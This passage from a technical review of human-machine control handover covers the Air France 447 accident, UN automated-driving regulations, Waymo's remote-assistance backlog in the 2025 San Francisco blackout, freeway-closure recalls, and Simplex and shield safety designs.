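| Based on remaining capacity | 1.1 s | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |
| No takeover | – | 478 | Not reported |

All three takeovers gave better results than leaving the autopilot in control. The late alert caused a much rougher transition, but the overall errors with the immediate and capacity-based alerts were too close to tell apart. With a milder fault, which only three people faced, the timing of the alert made no clear difference. Participants responded in about 1 second every time, but they were looking at the screen and expecting an alert. The experiment therefore supports a timely handover to someone who is ready, but it did not test handing over to a distracted driver, such as one who is reading.

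In a second design, the autopilot keeps flying while the pilot supervises, so a slow or confused pilot doesn't leave the aircraft without a controller. After a fault, the pilot enters a number that sets how far the autopilot relaxes its target to keep some control capacity in reserve. Eraslan and colleagues tested this with ten people and a simulated F-16 whose control surfaces lost most of their effectiveness in two stages. The aircraft followed its commands better than with any of three autopilots alone. But the participants had been trained on suitable numbers, and the screen showed them how severe each fault was, so the results don't show whether a pilot could work out the right number in a real emergency.

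### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The most detailed account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French agency that investigates civil aviation accidents. The aircraft's autopilot relied on airspeed readings from Pitot probes, small tubes that measure air pressure. The readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals blocked the probes, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two copilots took over while the captain was resting outside the cockpit.

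| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | The copilot at the controls says "I have the controls" |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The airspeed display on the left side is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and goes on for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
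| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

By the measures used in driving studies, this was a fast takeover. The aircraft's systems detected a real violation of an assumption, a pilot took control almost immediately, and the crew correctly identified the missing airspeed readings within 11 seconds. They had another 35 seconds before the continuous stall warning, longer than nearly all the time budgets tested with drivers.

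The takeover failed because the pilots responded incorrectly. The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Recovery required lowering the nose, but the copilot mostly kept pulling it up. Neither copilot connected the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it, and nobody in the cockpit recognised the stall.

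BEA gives several possible reasons. The copilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he mentioned an impression of speed and reduced the thrust. He may also have believed that an Airbus could not stall. The flight computers normally make a stall very unlikely by limiting what the pilot can do, but they had dropped this protection when the airspeed readings failed. The other copilot read out a message about the change, but its meaning may not have registered. The flight director, which displays steering guidance, was at times indicating that the crew should raise the nose.

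The stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, because the measured airspeeds had become invalid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to bring back the danger. This resembles the "silent false all-clear" that run-time monitors with missing data have to avoid, so an alarm that stops for lack of data should indicate why it stopped.

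The captain's return was a second takeover under even worse conditions. He hadn't seen the situation develop, and the copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything, while warnings sounded over their voices. He didn't identify the stall either. Shortly before he arrived, the second copilot had taken control, and the first had taken it back almost immediately without saying so. The 2014 model has only one operator, so it can't represent this kind of confusion.

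A better explanation of the faulty airspeed might have saved the flight, though better detection of it probably would not have. The crew received a series of separate messages and had to work out which procedure applied. This shows the practical importance of Seshia and colleagues' requirement that an operator be able to understand why an assumption has failed. The autopilot also gave up control as soon as the violation occurred, whereas the 2014 design requires the automatic controller to stay safe for a while after the alarm. A single accident can't show how often such takeovers fail, but this one shows that a long warning and a quick response are not enough for a takeover to succeed.

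### Skills that fade without practice

Bainbridge had described much of this problem 26 years earlier. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then rarely practises. Manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of when and how strongly to act. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, but after months of watching a machine, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is wrong, so they require more skill than usual from an operator who is out of practice.

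Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills by manual control, and that later generations would not have this experience. The findings on Air France 447 partly fit this. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but BEA found that airline pilots got no practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Their stall exercises took place at low altitude, and they knew what was coming. The copilots probably lacked the skill because they had never fully learned it, rather than because they had lost it.

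The argument applies less strongly to drivers who use automation on motorways but drive themselves elsewhere than to people who hardly ever drive by hand, because the first group keeps practising the basic skills. But even a skilled driver can lose track of the surrounding traffic within minutes.

One remedy is practice, for which Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, simulator training. Training fast reactions requires a realistic simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. BEA adds that surprise is part of the problem and that an exercise with a familiar script can't reproduce it. Another remedy is to give the person a continuing role, as in the supervisory design that Eraslan and colleagues tested. This may preserve awareness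 of the situation, but a pilot who only enters numbers still doesn't practise flying.

The need for practice also conflicts with one of the four criteria of the 2014 design, which calls for as few interventions as possible. Operators learn from frequent alarms, so the better the automation works, the less experience they gain. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

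She thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response rather than training. If engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

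## What happens when nobody responds, and how control returns to the machine

If the driver has not responded to the takeover request when the warning period ends, the automatic controller is still driving, but the theorem behind the 2014 design no longer covers it. Li and colleagues do not specify what the controller should do in this case.

A real car needs a fallback for when the driver doesn't respond. Usually the car warns the driver more strongly, then slows down and stops. This gives up part of the original guarantee to protect the rest. If car A stops, it will lose sight of B and fail at its task, but it may avoid a collision.

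Stopping is safe only under its own assumptions. The 2014 specification has a rule against collisions for each of the three cars, but the rules for B and C are assumptions about the environment. In the model, a stationary car A is safe because of the assumption that nobody drives into it. On a real motorway, a car can stop safely in its lane only if its brakes work and every driver behind it notices in time. If it heads for the hard shoulder, any lane in between must also be clear.

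### From the request to a standstill

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the sequence in seconds for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without further input from the driver. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

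If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the sequence is as follows:

| Time after the request starts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Keeps driving, gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and suspends films and other distractions on the car's own screens |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds a signal that the driver can feel |
| Up to 10 s | Keeps driving; may slow down, but normally may not stop unless the traffic requires it |
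| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill |
| After the stop | Switches itself off; the car stays where it is until someone drives it away |

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the first 10 seconds. The manoeuvre should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², and stopping at that rate takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the car doesn't slow down earlier, the whole sequence lasts at least 19 seconds and covers 524 metres. At 60 km/h, it lasts about 14 seconds and covers 201 metres. In the 2014 design, 10 seconds of safe driving after the alarm would require T = 21 with half-second steps.

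The system may start the manoeuvre immediately, without waiting the 10 seconds, after a severe failure such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The manufacturer has to declare which failures lead to this. The failure of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else also makes the system unsafe.

### What triggers a request

The regulation requires a takeover request in several situations:

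| Situation | When the request is due |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as reaching a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | On detection |
| A failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |
| The driver has left the seat for more than a second, or has unbuckled the seat belt | When the system detects this |
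| The driver seems unavailable | After a separate warning of at most 15 seconds |

The last two rows cover monitoring whether somebody is there to take over, which the 2014 design assumes without checking. The system needs at least two separate signs of an available driver within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. If the driver seems to be missing, the system responds by calling the driver, who may be unable to answer. If someone loses consciousness at 130 km/h and each check takes as long as the regulation allows, the request comes after 45 seconds. Even if the manoeuvre starts 10 seconds later, the car travels just over 2 kilometres before it stops.

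Only planned events come with a fixed amount of warning. By the calculation above, at 130 km/h the system must request a takeover at least 524 metres before a motorway exit. An unplanned event may leave much less time, so the regulation requires the system to handle sudden dangers itself. If normal braking cannot prevent a collision, the system must brake as hard as necessary or swerve, and it then continues driving.

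Car C's move in the 2014 example would probably fall under these rules. The system must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in, provided that the other car keeps its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. If the automated car is 10 m/s faster, it has to cope with any such cut-in that leaves it more than 1.18 seconds.

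This guarantee has explicit assumptions, and the regulation also covers what happens when they fail. If the other car cuts in more abruptly than assumed, the system may be unable to prevent the collision, but it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy. This closes the loophole that Bloem and colleagues described, in which a controller is allowed to do anything once the environment has broken an assumption.

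### Where the car stops

The manoeuvre has to end in the place that reduces the risk most "under the given circumstances". This can be an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in. Systems limited to 60 km/h do not have to be able to change lanes, so some of them can only stop in their current lane. Faster systems must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

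A lane change towards the hard shoulder depends on other drivers. The system should aim not to make an approaching driver brake harder than 3.7 m/s². In an ordinary lane change the limit is 3.0 m/s², so the fallback can demand more of other people than normal driving does. The clear distance behind the car has to be at least

B × Δv + Δv² / (2 × 3.7) + C × v

Here v is the car's own speed and Δv is how much faster the approaching vehicle is. B is the delay before the other driver brakes, typically 0.4 seconds, and C is the time gap that must remain, which is half a second when moving towards a slower lane. If the sensors detect no vehicle, the system must assume one is just out of range and driving 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to 160 km/h.

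On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car needs 58 metres of clear road behind it to change lanes at 100 km/h, and 124 metres at 60 km/h. Slowing down, the natural first step of a fallback, therefore makes it harder to leave the lane. The regulation adds to this problem because it generally rules out a lane change in the first 3 seconds of the manoeuvre, with exceptions such as when the hard shoulder is about to end. Braking at 4 m/s² for those 3 seconds would slow a car from 100 to 57 km/h. A designer would probably do better to have the car brake gently until it has changed lanes.

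The system may assume that an undetected vehicle on the hard shoulder is travelling at no more than 80 km/h. An ambulance passing a traffic jam on the shoulder would normally satisfy this assumption, but one on an open road might be travelling faster.

The fallback can also depend on the thing that has failed. If the lane markings have disappeared, the system can't use them to stop within its lane, and the regulation requires it to find a suitable path from the surrounding traffic and the road layout instead. A brake failure affects the automatic controller, the fallback and the driver. The regulation allows for the system no longer meeting the requirements after a severe failure, and requires only that it aim to make a safe handover possible.

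### What counts as a response

In the 2014 model, a hand on the wheel can be enough to set *active* to true. Under Regulation No. 157, however, holding the wheel during a takeover request switches the system off only if the driver is also attentive, for example looking at the road ahead or at the mirrors. The driver can also take over by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Using the brake, accelerator or indicator without holding the wheel starts a takeover request if the input is strong enough to seem intentional.

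These rules make an accidental takeover less likely, but under them the machine determines whether the person is fit to take control. A driver who grabs the wheel while looking over their shoulder may have to do more before the system disengages.

The regulation also departs from the principle that the person always has priority. Its introduction states that the driver can override the system at any time, but a later paragraph allows the system to weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision. The system may also delay a handover until an emergency manoeuvre ends. Li and colleagues' objection to overriding a person would apply to both exceptions.

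### The 2026 rules on automated driving

Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping systems. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted much broader rules in two versions with different legal effects. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

The first version is a global technical regulation, GTR No. 26. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries that belong to the underlying agreement should now start their own processes for adopting all or part of the regulation, or give notice that they cannot. The regulation does not bind carmakers until a country has adopted it.

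The second version, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July and issued a notice on 30 July that gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

The new rules distinguish two types of automated driving feature. The first, ADSF-1, may hand over control to a "fallback user" when it can no longer cope. The second, ADSF-2, must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition" without relying on a fallback user. Canada has suggested examples of where such a vehicle might stop, including in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot.

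According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares terms used in different countries, the UN rules require a fallback user to be inside the vehicle. Before the system finishes switching off, this person must be correctly seated, able to take over and touching the steering control. SAE International's definitions and one Chinese standard also allow the fallback user to be in a remote control room.

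It is less clear how the standards for stopping differ between the two types. Draft guidance had suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard, which would make little sense for vehicles that have nobody to ask to take over. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed a correction that would require both types to aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain. Days later, other experts recommended leaving out a related explanation because the working group had not fully explored the differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents on vehicle regulation.

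The approach also differs from Regulation No. 157, which specifies times of 4 and 10 seconds. Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Manufacturers can therefore choose a time budget that suits their system, but it is harder to tell from the text of the rules alone how an unresponsive driver will be handled.

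Several governments already want to make this treatment more explicit. For a meeting in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a series of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They would require the system to:

- stop the vehicle by itself if there is too little time for a safe handover, or if the time runs out and the user is not suitably engaged;
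- escalate its warnings if the user does not re-engage within the expected time, and keep them at that level until the user does;
- reduce its own control gradually as the user takes over, instead of letting go all at once.

They would also drop the requirement to touch the steering control. Instead, the user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have shown an appropriate response to the handover. Another change would specify that an early notice telling the user to prepare does not count as the start of a handover. The adopted text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins, so nobody can measure whether the user had enough time.

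GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group's timetable sets an intermediate milestone for any proposed amendments at the end of October 2027 and a final one a year later.

Data on how safely vehicles stop may also be scarce. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. They also don't have to report conflicts with other traffic on the way to a stop. A car that stops just beyond a bend could therefore count as a successful fallback. In July 2026, the working group postponed deciding how to treat a collision that the choice of stopping place may have contributed to.

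### Offering control back

If the driver does take over, the machine must eventually get control back, or one alarm would end the automation for the rest of the trip. Li and colleagues suggest that the system keep monitoring the environment while the person drives. When it reaches a state from which the automatic controller can again meet its specification, the advisory controller notifies the driver, who decides whether to hand back control. They present this as one possible approach and leave the details for future work.

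The weakness is that the automatic controller only needs to be able to succeed under the assumptions that the advisory controller monitors. A state can pass this test and still be one move from the next alarm, as in the opening position of the car-following example. If a driver accepted an offer to hand back control there, and C then made one of the monitored moves, the system would immediately ask the driver to take over again.

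A designer could prevent this by requiring a minimum distance from the next alarm. If the system offers to take back control only when an alarm is at least three moves away, the automation will run for at least two moves before it can call the driver again. But the driver has to stay in control for longer, and in heavy traffic the system might rarely reach a state that far from an alarm.

### Repeated switching

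The same problem arises when a monitor outputs a confidence instead of checking exact moves. Suppose that the system requests a takeover when its confidence in an assumption falls below 0.70, and offers control back when it reaches 0.70 again. Near the threshold, small errors in measurement are enough to switch control back and forth. Take these ten invented readings:

0.75, 0.69, 0.71, 0.68, 0.72, 0.69, 0.80, 0.86, 0.84, 0.88

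If the driver accepts every request and every offer at once, the results depend on the rule for returning control:

| Control returns when confidence is | Takeover requests | Last return of control |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.70 | 3 | Reading 7 |
| At least 0.85 | 1 | Reading 8 |
| At least 0.70, no sooner than 3 readings after the request | 2 | Reading 9 |
| At least 0.70, no sooner than 5 readings after the request | 1 | Reading 7 |

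The second rule leaves a gap between the two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The gap prevents repeated switching as long as it is wider than the random variation in the readings. ThriftyDAgger's stricter conditions for returning control to the robot serve this purpose.

A minimum waiting time limits how often requests can come, however much the readings vary. But the system may then return control while conditions are still poor, as it does under the third rule at reading 5, one reading before the next request. A designer can combine the two methods by requiring the confidence to stay above the higher threshold for some time. The waiting time should apply only to the return of control, because delaying a takeover request would use up the driver's time budget.

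Regulation No. 157 leaves no gap between the conditions for switching the system on and those for keeping it on. The driver must be seated, belted and available, the road and weather must be suitable, and the system must be free of relevant faults. If any of these conditions fails, the system normally has to request a takeover immediately. In intermittent heavy rain, the system could become available and unavailable every few minutes. Drivers can avoid most of the switching, because the system becomes active only when they deliberately turn it on, but it would be better if the manufacturer added a margin.

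One change proposed in October 2026 would let the machine take back control without an offer. While the driver is taking over, the system could increase its own control again if the vehicle is not responding safely. This would protect a driver who takes the wheel and steers badly. It could also cause rapid switching within a single handover if the system's criteria for safety differ from the driver's judgment, so it would need a gap or a waiting time as well.

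Regulation No. 157 is much stricter after a minimum risk manoeuvre. The driver cannot turn the system on again until the engine has been restarted. This precaution is sensible because a driver who missed every warning may be asleep or ill, and could otherwise send the car back into traffic under automatic control by pressing a button.

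## Remote staff who serve many vehicles at once

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. If it needs a person, it contacts a remote centre whose staff serve the whole fleet. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 people on duty at any time for its 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Each person answers a request and then waits for the next one, which can come from any vehicle, rather than watching particular vehicles.

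The 2014 design has a single operator who is always free to respond, so T only has to cover that person's takeover time. With shared staff, a vehicle may first have to wait for someone to become free, and how long it waits depends on how many other vehicles need help. Remote staff also usually give advice instead of driving.

### Confirming, guiding and driving

Remote staff can help a vehicle in three ways:

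| Kind of help | What the remote person does | Who controls the vehicle | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote confirmation | Answers a question, such as whether a junction is safe to cross | Automatic controller | No |
| Remote guidance | Suggests what to do, such as a path around an obstacle | Automatic controller, which can reject the suggestion | No |
| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Remote person | Yes |

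Only remote driving would make the *active* signal of the 2014 design true, because with confirmation and guidance the automatic controller stays in charge even though the vehicle has requested help.

Most US companies say they allow only the first two. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can't drive a truck remotely. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla, however, says in a letter published with Interiano's that its staff may drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo's letter says the company has never used remote driving, though it has a similar tool that lets a specialist move a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, staff had used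 that tool only in training.

Advice can still lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven companies, all of which said that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. It also cites a federal investigation that found that a Waymo vehicle, relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. A vehicle requests advice because it is uncertain, so it may fail to detect that the advice is wrong.

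None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff help their vehicles, so outsiders can't tell how close the staff are to their limit on a normal day.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

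Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, give more detail. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and SFMTA submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark; Waymo notices no significant problems for several hours |
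| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some vehicles back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo vehicle delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and tells vehicles to park or return |
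| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest, which the city calculated to be at most 64 cases. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

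The city's records almost certainly understate the disruption, because staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo vehicles blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline.

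The backlog explains much of this, but probably not all, because the vehicle at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge that Waymo describes. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the main problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. His explanation fits the later events better than the one at the substation. A car that waits for confirmation at a dark junction is working as designed, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block traffic across a city.

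### When every vehicle asks at once

The blackout violated the same assumption, that the traffic lights work, for many vehicles at once. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey says the company plans its staffing from expected trips and from request rates by city and time of day. This works when vehicles need help for unrelated reasons, because the total number of requests is then fairly steady, but a shared cause makes that number jump.

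An example with invented numbers shows how quickly staff can fall behind. A thousand vehicles each send one request for help an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. One person can answer 120 requests an hour, so 12 people can answer 1,440 and are busy about 69% of the time. If a power outage increases requests tenfold, to 10,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 8,560 requests an hour.

That growth can't continue for long if a waiting vehicle doesn't send further requests. The backlog then levels off when the vehicles still driving produce only as many requests as the staff can answer. If *n* vehicles are waiting, this happens when

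10 × (1,000 − n) = 1,440

which gives *n* = 856. At that point, 86% of the fleet is standing still, and each vehicle waits about 36 minutes for an answer, drives for 6 minutes and then has to ask again. It takes only about ten minutes for the first 700 vehicles to get stuck.

The company could keep more staff in reserve. In the example, it would need 84 people instead of 12, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the US government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

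The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked vehicle can't act on an answer until the one in front moves, so staff should help the front vehicle first. A system that treats each request separately may not follow this order. Smith also suggests that SAE Level 3 may describe a vehicle better than Level 4 if it pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for help, because it depends on a person to get out of a dangerous position.

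After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of service, which would be far too long in the example. Waymo can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which tells the vehicles why the signals are dark and reduces the number of requests.

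The second change deals with the cause of the backlog, but in the example it would have to eliminate about 86% of the requests before 12 people could keep up. Vehicles would also cross more dark junctions without a human check, when traffic is unusually disorderly. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution when its service was new. It has not published data on how safely vehicles cross dark signals with and without confirmation, which would be the best evidence for dropping the checks.

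Both changes address only failed traffic lights. An earthquake could also block roads and disrupt mobile networks, and vehicles would then need different help or be unable to request it. The city therefore wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies.

### Crashes during remote driving

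Remote driving could have cleared some of the blocked streets in San Francisco without sending anyone out. Tesla gives this as its reason for allowing remote driving. But moving a car takes longer than answering a question. If each move took five minutes, the 12 people in the example could move only 144 vehicles an hour.

A remote driver can also crash. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a report that Tesla filed with NHTSA about a Model Y in Houston. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. A remote operator took over, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla had reported two earlier incidents involving remote intervention, in July 2025 and January 2026, but this was the first time it listed the driver as remote on the reporting form.

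The low speed limit probably kept the damage small, but it didn't prevent the crash. A remote driver sees the road through cameras and with a delay. The report from Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and Tesla gave the office no figure for its own delay. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph but only 27 centimetres at 2 mph, so delay alone seems an unlikely explanation for the Houston crash. Three incidents can't show how risky remote driving is, because Tesla has not said how often its staff do it.

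### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Remote staff who only answer requests can't help a vehicle that doesn't send one. In 2026, Waymo's vehicles repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. The Washington Times (2026) lists the incidents behind a first recall in June: one in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven vehicles that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

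Eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated its software to reduce its vehicles' exposure to closed lanes, but Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three vehicles entered a coned-off section on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo vehicle met a "traffic break", in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. It briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked its way.

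California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls that appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The first concerns incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month.

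The second recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then temporarily obstructed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this on 6 November. The vehicle may have taken the officer's disappearance as permission to go, though the published account doesn't confirm this. That would be the same kind of error as a monitor treating missing data as an all-clear.

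The incidents also don't establish that a monitor failed to notice the closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the record of the June recall, attributes them to vehicles wrongly prioritising avoidance of other freeway hazards, not recognising the construction zone, or both. Under the first explanation, a vehicle could have recognised the closure and driven in anyway, so better detection would not have helped. Its description of the incidents doesn't record whether any vehicle asked for remote help.

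As in the blackout, several vehicles had the same problem on the same day. Vehicles that run the same software can all misjudge the same closure, and if they don't request help, the company sees no surge of requests to alert it. As an interim remedy, Waymo is keeping its whole fleet off freeways. This takes freeways out of the operational design domain. A vehicle can check on a map whether a road is a freeway, which is much easier than recognising an unexpected closure.

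## Responses to violated assumptions that keep control automatic

If nobody is available, or the danger develops too quickly for a person to help, the machine has to respond to a violated assumption by itself. It can switch to a simpler controller, correct unsafe outputs one at a time, follow a plan that already allows for violations, or change its own specification.

### A simpler controller in reserve

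The Simplex design uses two automatic controllers. The main one, such as a neural network, is capable but too complex to verify. The backup does much less, but engineers have proved that it can keep the machine safe when it takes over in any state within a certain region. A switch checks the machine's state many times a second and activates the backup just before the machine could leave that region. Run-time assurance is the general name for designs that keep an unverified controller within proven limits.

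Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and the backup can only brake. Let v be the car's speed, τ the time between checks, a the main controller's maximum acceleration and b the backup's braking rate. The main controller may keep control until the next check only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)² / (2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check. The last is the braking distance from the speed it could have reached by then. At 108 km/h (30 m/s), with a check every 0.1 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s², the total is 79 metres.

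A driver needs much more room to stop than the automatic backup does. A driver who responds in 2.72 seconds, the average in driving studies, needs 157 metres, and one who takes 7 seconds needs 285. The backup can therefore wait longer for confirmation that the danger is real, which should mean fewer needless interventions.

The switch does not have to identify which of the main controller's assumptions has failed. It responds the same way to an unfamiliar road or a programming error, as long as it measures the distance correctly. But the backup has its own assumptions, including how hard the car can brake. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², a car that starts braking at the last permitted moment still hits the obstacle at 77 km/h. The backup also protects only safety, so a car that stops in time has still not completed its trip.

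### Shields that correct single outputs

A shield intervenes more narrowly, checking each output before the machine acts on it and replacing only the unsafe ones, so the controller can otherwise continue with its task. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, trace shields back to the Simplex design.

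The shield treats an output as unsafe if that output would let the environment force a violation later. This ensures the shield still has a safe replacement available. The shield's guarantee holds whatever the controller does, so it doesn't depend on the controller's assumptions.

The controller can include a person. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016), an operator and a planning program fly a drone between waypoints on a map, and a shield checks each waypoint they send. The operator may be tired or overworked and forget a safety rule, the planner may have a bug, or a transmission fault may corrupt a command. The shield enforces rules such as leaving a restricted zone within two time steps and returning to base within ten when the battery is low. This reverses the priority in the 2014 takeover design, because the shield can overrule the operator.

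A correction by the shield can leave the drone behind its plan indefinitely. Suppose the operator tells the drone to stay at waypoint 12, which is inside the restricted zone. The shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead, but the planner continues as if the drone were still at 12. If the planner next chooses waypoint 13, which has no direct link to 15, the drone has to go through 14 first and falls behind.

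An earlier kind of shield had to end every correction within *k* steps, and no such shield exists for this drone. Humphrey and colleagues introduced "admissible" shields, which end the correction within a fixed number of steps if possible. Otherwise, these shields choose the replacement that would let the drone catch up soonest if the operator and planner cooperated, for example by waiting at waypoint 13.

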